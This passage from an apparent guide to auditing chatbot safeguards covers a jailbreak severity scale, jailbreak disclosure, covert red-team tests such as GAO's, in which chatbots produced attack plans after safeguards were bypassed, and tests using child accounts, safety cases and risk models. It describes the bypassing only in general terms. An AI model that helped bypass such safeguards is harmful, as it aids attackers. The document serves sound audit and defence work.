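- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
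- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The sum of the four scores sets a provisional level. The rater can raise that level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but cannot lower it. If capability gain is 0, the rater stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however public or easy to use it is.

Here are ratings from three dates for an invented jailbreak that gets a chatbot to find flaws in accounting software. For simplicity, every axis runs from 0 to 4.

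| | First report | A month later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2: finds flaws that free scanners miss, but an expert must weed out false ones | 2 | 0: free scanners now find the same flaws |
| Breadth | 1: works on one type of flaw | 1 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1: needs skilled prompting and many retries | 3: someone has improved it, and it usually works on the second try | Not scored |
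| Discoverability | 0: only a trusted researcher knows it | 4: someone has posted it online | Not scored |
| Result | Total of 4 | Total of 10 | CJS-0 |

Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then would have given attackers something valuable, but finding it today gives them nothing because every scanner detects it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

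If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the jailbreak's capability gain was probably 0 and its rating CJS-0. An official who thought the technique could also find harder flaws would have scored capability gain and breadth higher. Both sides could have used the scale to identify which test to run next, although it would not have settled their dispute.

### Problems with the scale

Adding the scores can give very different dangers the same total. A secret technique that gives specialists a devastating new ability against one type of target might score 5 (4 + 1 + 0 + 0), and a public trick of little use that takes great skill to apply could also score 5 (1 + 0 + 0 + 4). The rater may raise the first one's level, but that depends on the rater's judgement, which a common scale is supposed to make less important.

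The rule about capability gain also makes ratings depend on a moving baseline. As other models improve, more jailbreaks drop to CJS-0, even though the chatbot's behaviour hasn't changed. An auditor who sees a provider's ratings fall from year to year should re-rate some old cases against the old baseline before concluding that the safeguards have improved.

Resilient Cyber criticises the scale for not accounting for where a model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a system that can change a company's live servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and on which Anthropic modelled its proposal, has the same problem. A CVSS score does not show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether they can reach the affected system, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair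 deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS scores.

CNAS proposed four axes a week before Anthropic published the draft. Three of them roughly match Anthropic's, but the fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an extended task that the model carries out by itself. A technique that fails after one reply is much less useful for a cyberattack that takes dozens of steps, and the CJS scale has no separate score for depth.

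The scale also doesn't cover fraud. An auditor could borrow the axes for the bank messages, but would need to rewrite the descriptions. Fraud specialists gain little from one more scam text, so a rater who looked only for new expertise would score the capability gain close to 0. The harm comes mostly from volume, so the scores should reflect how many more texts a novice can produce in a day.

### Who does the rating

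Developers currently rate most of the jailbreaks that outsiders report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that this gives developers a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. The rating criteria are often secret and differ between companies, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for reporting weapons-related jailbreaks require researchers to stay silent. A researcher who thinks a rating is too low therefore has little chance of getting anyone else to review it.

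Some reports apparently get no rating. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open, because anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement and researchers may publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company.

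Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and could benefit from more demand for outside testing, but the conflict of interest he and Barton-Cooper describe is real. They welcome the CJS scale and want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and published statistics would include those decisions. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, rate them and tell every affected company. The CERT Coordination Center has handled reports of software flaws in a similar way since 1988.

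Leaving developers out altogether would create other problems, because they can reproduce a jailbreak on the exact version that customers use and search their logs for people who have already tried it, which an outside rater usually can't. The industry is also still writing the rules itself. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. The system covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

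An auditor can test whether a developer understates severity without waiting for a clearinghouse. Two outside experts could re-rate 60 jailbreak reports that the developer has closed, without seeing its ratings, and settle their own differences before comparing their ratings with the developer's. Suppose they rate 18 reports higher than the developer did, two lower and 40 the same. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because if careless errors go in both directions about equally often, the chance of a split at least that lopsided towards higher ratings is about 1 in 5,000. The experts might still be stricter than the published criteria require, so the auditor should have the developer explain its reasoning in each of the 18 cases before reporting that it understates severity.

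## Testing the live product

A test score or severity rating describes the system somebody tested, which may not be the one customers use. Testers often send their messages through the API, because a program can send thousands overnight. The consumer app adds a hidden system prompt, often adds web search and memory of earlier chats, and may have its own filters and age limits. Any of these could determine whether a fraudster gets usable scam texts, so an auditor has to test the app itself to learn how it responds.

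### The same questions by API and by app

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) measured how much benchmark results differ between the API and the web interface. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts through both to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Six of the nine benchmarks covered general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense, and the researchers cut these from 28,659 questions to the 858 most informative. The other three tested social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy, the tendency to side with users whatever they have done.

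The researchers put most of their effort into making the comparison fair. They asked every question in a new chat in a fresh browser, with memory turned off. A program waited until every session was ready, then submitted the question by both routes within seconds, so a model update was unlikely to affect only one route. The researchers also turned off web search and other tools. Gemini's search could not be turned off, so they told the model not to use it.

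Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the app. For ChatGPT, using the app instead of the API made about as much difference as going back from GPT 5.4 to GPT 5.3. The gap varied a good deal between systems and benchmarks, and the ranking of the systems could change between the app and the API.

The API's answers were also more consistent. Wang and colleagues asked each question five times by each route and calculated how often two tries were both right or both wrong. If a chatbot gets a question right four times out of five, six of the ten possible pairs match, which is 60%. This measure averaged 2.1 points higher for the API.

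The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the app. They added the providers' purported system prompts, which had circulated online, and varied the settings for randomness and reasoning length. Some of these changes affected the results, but none reliably made the API's results match the app's. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real ones might have worked better.

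Providers don't generally reveal exactly which version of a model their app uses, so part of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models. The study also used Enterprise accounts for ChatGPT and turned off memory and search, so it tested a plainer product than most people use.

None of the nine benchmarks measured refusals, so the study doesn't show whether the app is more or less safe than the API. Extra filters could make the app safer, or a system prompt that encourages the model to be accommodating could make it less safe. Even a gap of a few points would matter a lot for safeguards, because the failure rates auditors care about are often small. If an API test finds harmful replies in 1% of conversations, the rate in the app might be 0.2% or 4%, and more API tests wouldn't show which.

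A sensible compromise is to run the large test through the API and repeat a random part of it in the app, where testing is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, partly to respect the providers' limits and partly to avoid triggering bot detection. At that pace, 300 conversations of 20 messages each would take five days of continuous testing. The researchers have published their tool for sending questions through the web interfaces, so auditors don't have to type them by hand.

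### When a copy can stand in for the product

Some chatbots, such as the shoe shop's assistant, have no API that outsiders can use, so testers may use a copy built with a guess at the shop's instructions. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* describes a chatbot as a model combined with instructions, examples used for further training, or outside components such as content moderation. It argues that methods for auditing models don't carry over directly to chatbots, and offers an auditing method that requires only the ability to send messages. The researchers tested Amazon's live shopping assistant, Rufus, this way and found that it gave worse answers to questions in minority dialects of English, and that typing errors made the problem worse.

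A copy is good enough when the answer depends only on parts the tester can reproduce. The shoe shop could use a copy to compare two drafts of its system prompt. An auditor could use one to rehearse a test and find flaws in the grading instructions before spending time on the live product. Auditors still have to test filters and monitoring on the live product.

Before relying on a copy, the auditor should send it and the real product the same requests and compare the replies one by one. Here is an invented result for 100 requests:

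| | Product refuses | Product answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy refuses | 56 | 14 |
| Copy answers | 16 | 14 |

The product and the copy differed on 30 of the 100 requests, even though the product refused 72 in total and the copy refused 70. Some variation is normal, so the auditor should also send the requests to the product a second time. If only eight of the product's results change, the copy is a poor stand-in, and the similar totals are a coincidence.

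### The GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested four chatbots without telling the providers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report requested by Senator Maggie Hassan, covers almost every step of a live test.

GAO chose the four most-used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After talking to experts, it settled on two scenarios, an attack meant to kill many people and an attack meant to cause economic damage, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. GAO labeled the platforms A, B, C and D in the published results, so readers can't tell which chatbot did what.

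The fullest account of what happened next is *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary by a company founder who writes about chatbot failures. According to Brinsa, the investigators opened individual accounts under false identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts from academic studies, NIST (the US standards agency) and MITRE (a non-profit research organisation), but these failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each message on the chatbot's last answer. They started with free accounts and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. They had agreed to stop once a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it.

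GAO's summary confirms how the investigators chose and assigned the platforms. It doesn't mention the false identities, the failed prompts or the stopping rule, so readers depend on Brinsa's reading of the full report for those details.

If the account is right, all four chatbots would have passed a test that used only the prewritten prompts. The providers may well have trained their models to refuse those prompts.

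GAO got a plan from every platform in less than 12 hours. All four platforms had refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got around these safeguards with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", which it did not publish.

### Checking whether the plans would work

The investigators then checked the plans, a step testers often skip. They asked experts which parts they could safely verify, researched the details and visited some of the places the chatbots had suggested. They found mistakes, including a map that had roads in the wrong places, according to *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026). GAO called a plan viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions", and did not test every step. On the scale for bank messages, a plan with mistakes like this would probably get a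 3, for plausible help with mistakes the user would have to fix.

On the summary page of *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new. It says the chatbots added speed by combining the information into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That is plausible, but measuring the time saved would require a comparison group using only a search engine.

Monitoring apparently did little to stop the investigators. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing had ended, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day. GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. The providers' logs might resolve this, and would also show when each system first flagged the account.

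### How the companies replied

All four companies said their products had improved since the test. Google and OpenAI said GAO had tested earlier versions of their models. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings, according to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. It also objected to the comparison between models and said it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can fail, reports FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

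One company, which FedScoop does not name, discussed more than 300 of GAO's prompts with the agency. It said that a third had led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections towards something less harmful. That leaves almost no room for harmful replies, yet GAO got a plan from every platform. The rounding could hide a few harmful replies, or the plan could have come partly from answers that looked benign individually.

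OpenAI gave more precise figures in its letter to GAO, as Brinsa reports it. The company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. But GAO was asking whether the conversation as a whole gave a user a workable plan, and by that measure ChatGPT failed its only test. Both figures can be correct. An auditor would want to read all 325 responses, checking whether the 322 that passed include parts of the plan that were each acceptable on their own.

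OpenAI also graded the responses against its current policy, which may differ from the one in force when ChatGPT wrote them. It would find more failures than under the earlier policy if it had tightened its rules since the spring, and fewer if it had relaxed them.

### What four tests can support

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, concluded that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state. Each platform was tested once. According to Lichtenberg, Walsh also said that the tests were not "a statistically significant sample".

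How much that matters depends on the claim. One failure is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, and GAO has four. Estimating how often it fails is much harder. If a tester succeeds in a single attempt on some platform, that rules out only true success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence, because even a 5% rate would produce a success one time in 20.

Taking the four tests together gives a somewhat stronger result. Suppose the chance of success is the same on every platform, p. Then the chance of four successes in a row is:

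p⁴

This falls to 5% when p is about 47%. So with 95% confidence, testers like these would succeed on platforms like these at least 47% of the time. Assuming equal chances is crude, since the platforms and scenarios differ, but the four successes do not seem to have been extraordinary luck.

Even a reader who knew which letter stood for which company couldn't use these tests to rank the chatbots. All four failed, and each was tested on only one of the two scenarios, so a difference between two plans could come from the scenario rather than the chatbot.

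The results also provide little evidence about novices. FedScoop quoted Hassan as saying that a terrorist could log on and leave with a "concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. The testers were professional investigators who could consult experts, though their accounts may have looked like those of ordinary people. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. An inexperienced attacker might not notice that the map was wrong.

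Only another test could confirm the companies' plausible claim to have improved since the spring. It would need new testers starting from scratch, in case the providers have merely blocked GAO's techniques. If five testers tried both scenarios on all four platforms, with the same limit of 24 working hours, the 40 tests would take at most 960 hours, or about six months for one full-time person. Each platform would have ten results. Ten successes out of ten would put the success rate at 74% or more, and none out of ten would put it at 26% or less. The test could therefore at least distinguish a chatbot that nearly always fails from one that rarely does.

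GAO made no recommendations, and its report does not set a standard for how long a chatbot should be able to resist misuse. An auditor who wanted to pass or fail the four products would need to set one.

### Accounts that pose as children

Adult testers check limits that apply only to children, such as GPT-6 Astra's, by opening accounts that give a child's age. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate and the broadcaster CNN ran such a test in late 2025, with 18 scenarios on ten chatbots.

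Eighteen scenarios are enough to expose a chatbot that fails often but too few to show that a chatbot is safe, because one that failed in 15% of such scenarios would have about a 5% chance of passing all 18. Small differences in ranking also mean little. Suppose one chatbot fails 12 of the 18 scenarios, and another fails nine of those 12 and no others. If the two were equally safe, all three differences would favour the same chatbot a quarter of the time.

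The number of failures on a child's account also doesn't show whether the child safeguards did anything. For that, the tester needs an adult's account that sends the same requests. Imagine 60 requests that a provider's rules allow for adults but not for children:

| Account | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| Registered as an adult, age never mentioned | 54 |
| Registered as a 14-year-old | 21 |
| Registered as an adult, but the user mentions being 14 | 48 |

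The provider's limits clearly have an effect when the account has a child's birth date, although the chatbot still gave 21 answers it should not have given. They barely work for a child who lied about their age at sign-up and then mentions school or age in conversation. That third account is probably the most realistic, since a child can avoid the limits by typing a different birth year.

A provider that estimates users' ages from their behaviour is harder to test. A 35-year-old researcher pretending to be 14 may still write like an adult, so the provider may treat the account as an adult's. The researcher would then report that the limits for children had failed, when in fact the age estimate had failed or had correctly identified an adult. Basing the test messages on how teenagers really write would help. It would help more if the provider revealed after the test how it had classified each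 account.

The test also needs requests that a child should be able to make, such as questions about puberty or what to do when a friend mentions self-harm. Testers shouldn't use real children to make harmful requests, even though that would be more realistic.

### Rules that stand in a tester's way

GAO is a government agency and was acting on a senator's request. Most outside testers have neither advantage, and all four providers ban attempts to bypass their safeguards, at least without permission. Giving a false age or identity may break other rules. Testers can ask for permission, but the test would then no longer be covert, and a provider that knows which accounts belong to testers could treat them differently.

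As with planted accounts, a few senior people at the provider can agree to the test, but they should not learn which accounts the testers will use. Their written permission should cover false identities and attempts to bypass safeguards, and name someone who can restore suspended accounts after the test. The permission can't authorise anything illegal, so some subjects will remain off limits.

Account suspensions also affect the success rate. Suppose that in ten tests, three testers get a prohibited result, three run out of time and four lose their accounts first. The testers' success rate is 50% if the report leaves out the four suspensions, and 30% if it counts them as failed attempts. The second figure is fairer where a suspension would stop a fraudster. Where anyone can open a new account in five minutes, the tester should do the same and carry on, and the report should give the time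 lost. The auditor has to choose which rule to use before the test starts.

### Confidentiality and bounties

A tester who accepts a provider's invitation gets better access, usually in return for confidentiality. That can distort what the public learns even if every tester is honest. For example, a provider might invite five teams, two of which break the safeguards. If the agreements let the provider choose which reports to publish, it could release only the other three. Each would be accurate, but readers would still get the wrong impression. Requiring the provider to announce how many tests it has commissioned, before any results come in, would let readers see that two reports are missing.

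Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks, are a cheap way to find weaknesses because the provider pays only for success, but they don't reliably measure how strong the safeguards are. If a programme pays for two jailbreaks in a year, 1,000 skilled people may have tried hard, or hardly anyone may have taken part. An auditor should ask the provider how many people took part and roughly how long they spent, because the number of awards is close to meaningless without that information.

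Developers have a good reason to want weapons-related jailbreaks in particular kept secret. Anyone can copy a published jailbreak, and it may work on models from other companies that haven't been warned. Even a developer that knows about a jailbreak needs time to retrain a filter and check that the new version doesn't block too many legitimate users. FedScoop reports that GAO withheld its prompts and the details of the attacks for safety.

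That argument supports keeping the jailbreak itself secret, but it is a much weaker reason to hide how long the jailbreak took to find, how severe the result was, when the developer heard about it or whether the repair worked. These facts would not help an attacker much, and customers and regulators need them to judge the product. An agreement could allow testers to publish them after a fixed period, say 90 days, even if the developer has not finished its repairs.

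Secrecy can also leave a developer unable to answer a finding. GAO shared its findings with companies that asked, according to ABC News, but Anthropic still said it could not verify them. Outsiders can't judge from that exchange whether Anthropic had too little evidence or GAO had good reason to hold some back. A tester can reduce this problem by saving complete transcripts, along with the date, time, account and the model name shown in the app. If the tester doesn't want to give the developer everything, an independent expert both sides accept could read the transcripts and try to reproduce the result.

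Testers without an invitation may not find anyone to tell, as Barton-Cooper's report to xAI showed. An auditor should look for a reporting channel before testing begins and write down what happens when someone uses it. A criterion might be:

> A staff member who can order a change to the safeguards replies to each credible report of a serious jailbreak within two working days.

An auditor with access to records can trace how past reports were handled, from receipt to fix. An outsider can only send a report and wait for a response, but getting no reply within two weeks of a well-documented report of a serious jailbreak would already be a finding.

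## Deciding whether the safeguards are adequate

An auditor might find that experts need 40 hours to find a jailbreak, that monitoring gets a tester posing as a criminal suspended after ten hours, and that a filter wrongly blocks one legitimate conversation in 2,000. To decide whether the safeguards are adequate, someone also has to estimate how much harm still gets through and decide how much is acceptable.

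The auditor also has to remember what each test examined. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, separates evaluations of a model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and the effect of AI access on people's performance, because these evaluations can support different conclusions. For example, a trial in which novices write better scams with a chatbot's help shows that the chatbot is useful to fraudsters, but provides little evidence about its filters.

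### The UK institute's example safety case

The AI Security Institute's process for assessing safeguards ends with a safety case. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the institute, wrote one for an invented developer. Without safeguards, this developer's chatbot could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. It has to show that the safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold, T, such as a number of deaths or an amount of damage per year.

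Three claims support that conclusion:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The chatbot can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm | Experts' reading of tests of what the model can do |
| With the safeguards and procedures in place, the added risk along that route stays below T | Red teaming, a risk model and a plan to fix problems within a month |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove them |

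The evidence for the last claim looks weak. The developer is the party most likely to weaken the safeguards, perhaps to reduce over-blocking, so an auditor should ask who can approve such a change.

To support the middle claim, the developer measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route, and a paid red team tries to get them answered. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent for each tester. Repeatedly banning testers would waste their time, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their hours. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and this determines the penalty.

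The developer then converts effort into risk:

time needed with safeguards = requests needed / requests per day + time spent evading safeguards

Suppose an attack requires 300 answers and a novice can use ten a day. Without safeguards, the novice needs 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success, and many will have given up by then. Experts estimate how many would keep going. The developer calculates the expected harm with the safeguarded chatbot, subtracts the harm expected if it had never released the chatbot, and compares the difference with T.

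The result depends heavily on the experts' estimates and on the model's assumptions, some of which Clymer and colleagues acknowledge are false. For example, the model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, although more people might try if a chatbot makes attacks easier. It also assumes that the chatbot affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues think developers can compensate for false assumptions by choosing cautious values. The red team has to be more skilled than the average novice and motivated to succeed, so the developer pays testers for breaking the safeguards and doesn't give them shares in the company. A novice here means someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so the argument doesn't cover a trained biologist or a well-funded gang.

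The approach works best for harms that take weeks or months to prepare, because the developer has time to react. Clymer and colleagues concede that a safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to do significant harm. The bank messages pose this problem, since one text may be enough. For petty fraud, an auditor would do better to test against a specific criterion than to ask for a full safety case.

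### A simplified calculation

A smaller model with single numbers in place of curves makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. Suppose 1,000 people a year would like a chatbot's help with a serious cyberattack. The expected number of extra attacks is:

extra attacks = N × (1 − d) × D / (B + D) × u

- N is the number of would-be misusers, here 1,000.
- d is the share whom the safeguards deter from making a real effort, here 60%.
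- B is the average time it takes to get through the safeguards, here 40 hours.
- D is the average time before the provider detects and suspends the user, here 10 hours.
- u is how much the chatbot's help raises a person's chance of carrying out an attack. Here it rises from 1% to 6%, or 5 percentage points.

The chance of getting through before detection is D / (B + D), assuming that breakthroughs and detections each happen at a steady rate and that suspended users can't return. With these numbers, it is 10 / 50, or 20%. Of the 400 people who make a real effort, 80 get help, which leads to four extra attacks a year, compared with 50 without any safeguards.

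If the provider has set its threshold at five extra attacks a year, the safeguards pass. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | From | To | Extra attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 4 |
| Would-be misusers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 8 |
| Share deterred | 60% | 40% | 6 |
| Time to get through | 40 hours | 30 minutes | 19 |
| Time to detection | 10 hours | 40 hours | 10 |
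| Effect of the chatbot's help | 5 points | 10 points | 8 |

The time it takes to get past the safeguards makes the biggest difference. It could drop from 40 hours to 30 minutes overnight if someone posts a working jailbreak. Ineffective suspensions would do about as much damage, because all 400 people could keep trying until they succeeded.

A published jailbreak would probably also encourage people who had been deterred to try. If the share deterred fell to 20% at the same time, the number of extra attacks would rise to 38. Changing one assumption at a time misses this combined effect, as does the simulation that Clymer and colleagues use to study a sudden jailbreak, because it assumes that the jailbreak doesn't affect how many people try.

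No safeguard test can measure the number of would-be misusers. If experts could only narrow it down to between 100 and 10,000, the estimate would range from 0.4 to 40 extra attacks. An auditor should report the full range and say whether the safeguards would still pass at the upper end.

### The threshold for action

The developer in the example safety case keeps testing after release and has to act before the estimated risk exceeds the threshold T, either by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access to the chatbot. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, a figure they describe as arbitrary. In their simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices still needed time to carry out their attacks.

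The margin is smaller in the simplified model, where attacks follow immediately. If a published jailbreak works for one month of the year and the other 11 months are normal, the total rises from 4 to about 5.3, which is over the limit. Fixing the jailbreak in two weeks would keep the total at about 4.6. Whether safeguards are adequate can therefore depend on the speed of repair, so an auditor should check how long some past repairs took instead of accepting the planned repair time.

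Many developers haven't set a threshold that anyone could test. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' plans for managing catastrophic risk, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The plans often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Several also measured risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. If a provider has no usable threshold, the auditor can still estimate the risk, but whoever calls it acceptable is making a choice about other people's safety. A regulator, or at least the company's board, should make that choice, and the auditor should name whoever made it.

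### GovAI's proposal for biological misuse

GovAI proposed a more uniform way to judge safeguards against biological misuse in 2026. Its seven recommendations to developers are, in short:

1. Report results on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk, along with false alarms on harmless prompts.
2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs afterwards.
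3. Judge adequacy separately for each major way of offering the model.
4. Specify how safeguards must get stronger as the model becomes more helpful for biological misuse, even within one capability tier.
5. Report how new findings lead to reassessment and updates.
6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Add other oversight wherever trusted access relaxes the model's restrictions.

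The fourth recommendation addresses a weakness of sorting models into tiers. A tier system may require the same safeguards for two models even if one would raise a novice's chance of success by two percentage points and the other by four. If the same number of people get past the safeguards, the second model adds twice the risk.

Deployments need separate verdicts when their safeguards differ. If the consumer app has monitoring but a business customer's contract rules out logs, a single verdict on the model would be wrong for one of the two services. In the simplified calculation, removing detection from the business service would eventually let all 400 determined users get through.

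GovAI notes that current evaluations focus on the model and leave out many other safeguards, including access checks and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine results from all these areas into "safeguard levels", which would show whether a deployment is adequate against different kinds of attackers. For example, a service might reach the level needed to stop a novice but not a state-backed group.

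The results are difficult to combine. Suppose one provider scores 3 out of 3 for access checks and filters but 0 for monitoring, and another scores 2 for each. Both average 2, although the first would never notice a misuser who got past its access checks and filters. Using the lowest score would rate the first provider at 0, which ignores how few people would get past them. It seems better to set the level from an end-to-end test in which testers imitate the attacker in question, and use the separate scores to explain the result.

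### Assurance levels and what access buys

Safeguard levels describe how strong the protection is, but readers of an audit also need to know how far to trust the auditor's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this:

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly properties of particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for leading developers |
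| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

A high assurance level is not a good grade. An AAL-2 audit could establish with some confidence that a provider's safeguards are terrible.

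With more access, an auditor can rule out more of the ways a good result could be misleading. In the earlier example of flagged fraud conversations, if the provider picks 100 conversations and sends their review times, the auditor can check only whether reviewers opened those 100 promptly. With direct access to the log, the auditor can draw the sample, so the provider can't leave out embarrassing cases. With access to the live system and its change history, the auditor can also check whether anyone deleted entries or hired temporary reviewers for the week of the audit.

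*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes embedded assessors, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. In March 2026, an assessor from the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks at Anthropic and found several previously unknown weaknesses in how the company monitors its AI agents.

### When an opinion expires

An audit opinion covers one version of a product over a short period. For the bank messages, it might read:

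Between 9 and 20 November 2026, three of 20 novices obtained 50 usable bank texts from the free consumer app. The criterion allowed at most one novice to succeed, so the safeguards did not meet it. The tests were in English and used version 14 of the fraud filter, and the chatbot could not send email.

Brundage and colleagues want every finding to include conditions like these and to expire automatically when an important condition no longer holds. They propose occasional in-depth reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, reviews after major changes, and constant automated checks of anything that changes quickly.

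Not every change calls for a full audit. An auditor could agree a list with the provider in advance:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model | Refusals, filters and the two together, because the filters may not suit the new model's answers |
| New tool, such as email | Whole tasks that use the tool, and whether monitoring covers its actions |
| Changed filter or threshold | Detection and false alarms, by subject and language |
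| Published jailbreak | That jailbreak and close variants on the live product, and the logs for earlier use |
| New type of account or customer | Access checks, and every safeguard that the provider relaxed |
| Serious incident | Whichever safeguard should have prevented it, and how staff responded |

The provider might not announce a change, or might not realise that an update has affected the safeguards, so a small automated test can help the auditor notice. Suppose the auditor sends 300 harmful requests every night and usually gets six prohibited answers, a rate of 2%. An alarm set at 14 or more prohibited answers would go off by chance only about once a year, assuming failures are independent. If an update raised the rate to 6%, the alarm would go off on most nights. These requests should stay secret, like those in any fixed test set, and some should go through the consumer app as well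 as the API.

An audit opinion goes out of date as attackers learn, even if the product doesn't change. It therefore needs both a list of triggers for reassessment and an expiry date, perhaps six months away for a fraud filter.

### What the law requires

In the EU, providers of general-purpose AI models can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the groups behind the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to the European Commission, that chapter matters only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

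These signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. A provider can skip the outside evaluation if it has already shown that a comparable model is safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. An auditor should ask for evidence of those efforts, because offering one evaluator three days' work at short notice is not a reasonable effort.

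The code also calls for evaluators to have adequate access, for example to the model's reasoning and to versions with the fewest safeguards. But as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out, it doesn't specify what counts as appropriate access in practice. Outside evaluators often get limited access and little information or time. An evaluation of a model also doesn't have to cover whether anyone reads the flags.

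Commitment 8 of the code also helps auditors trace who is responsible for risk. Providers must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. They must also give the people who do these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). If the executive in charge of launching products holds three of the four jobs, an auditor has good reason to doubt the assurance.

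Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Enforcement can also include demanding access to a model or recalling it. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

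Illinois has gone further by requiring a yearly audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. From 1 January 2028, they must also hire an independent third party each year to check that they comply with these requirements. The duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

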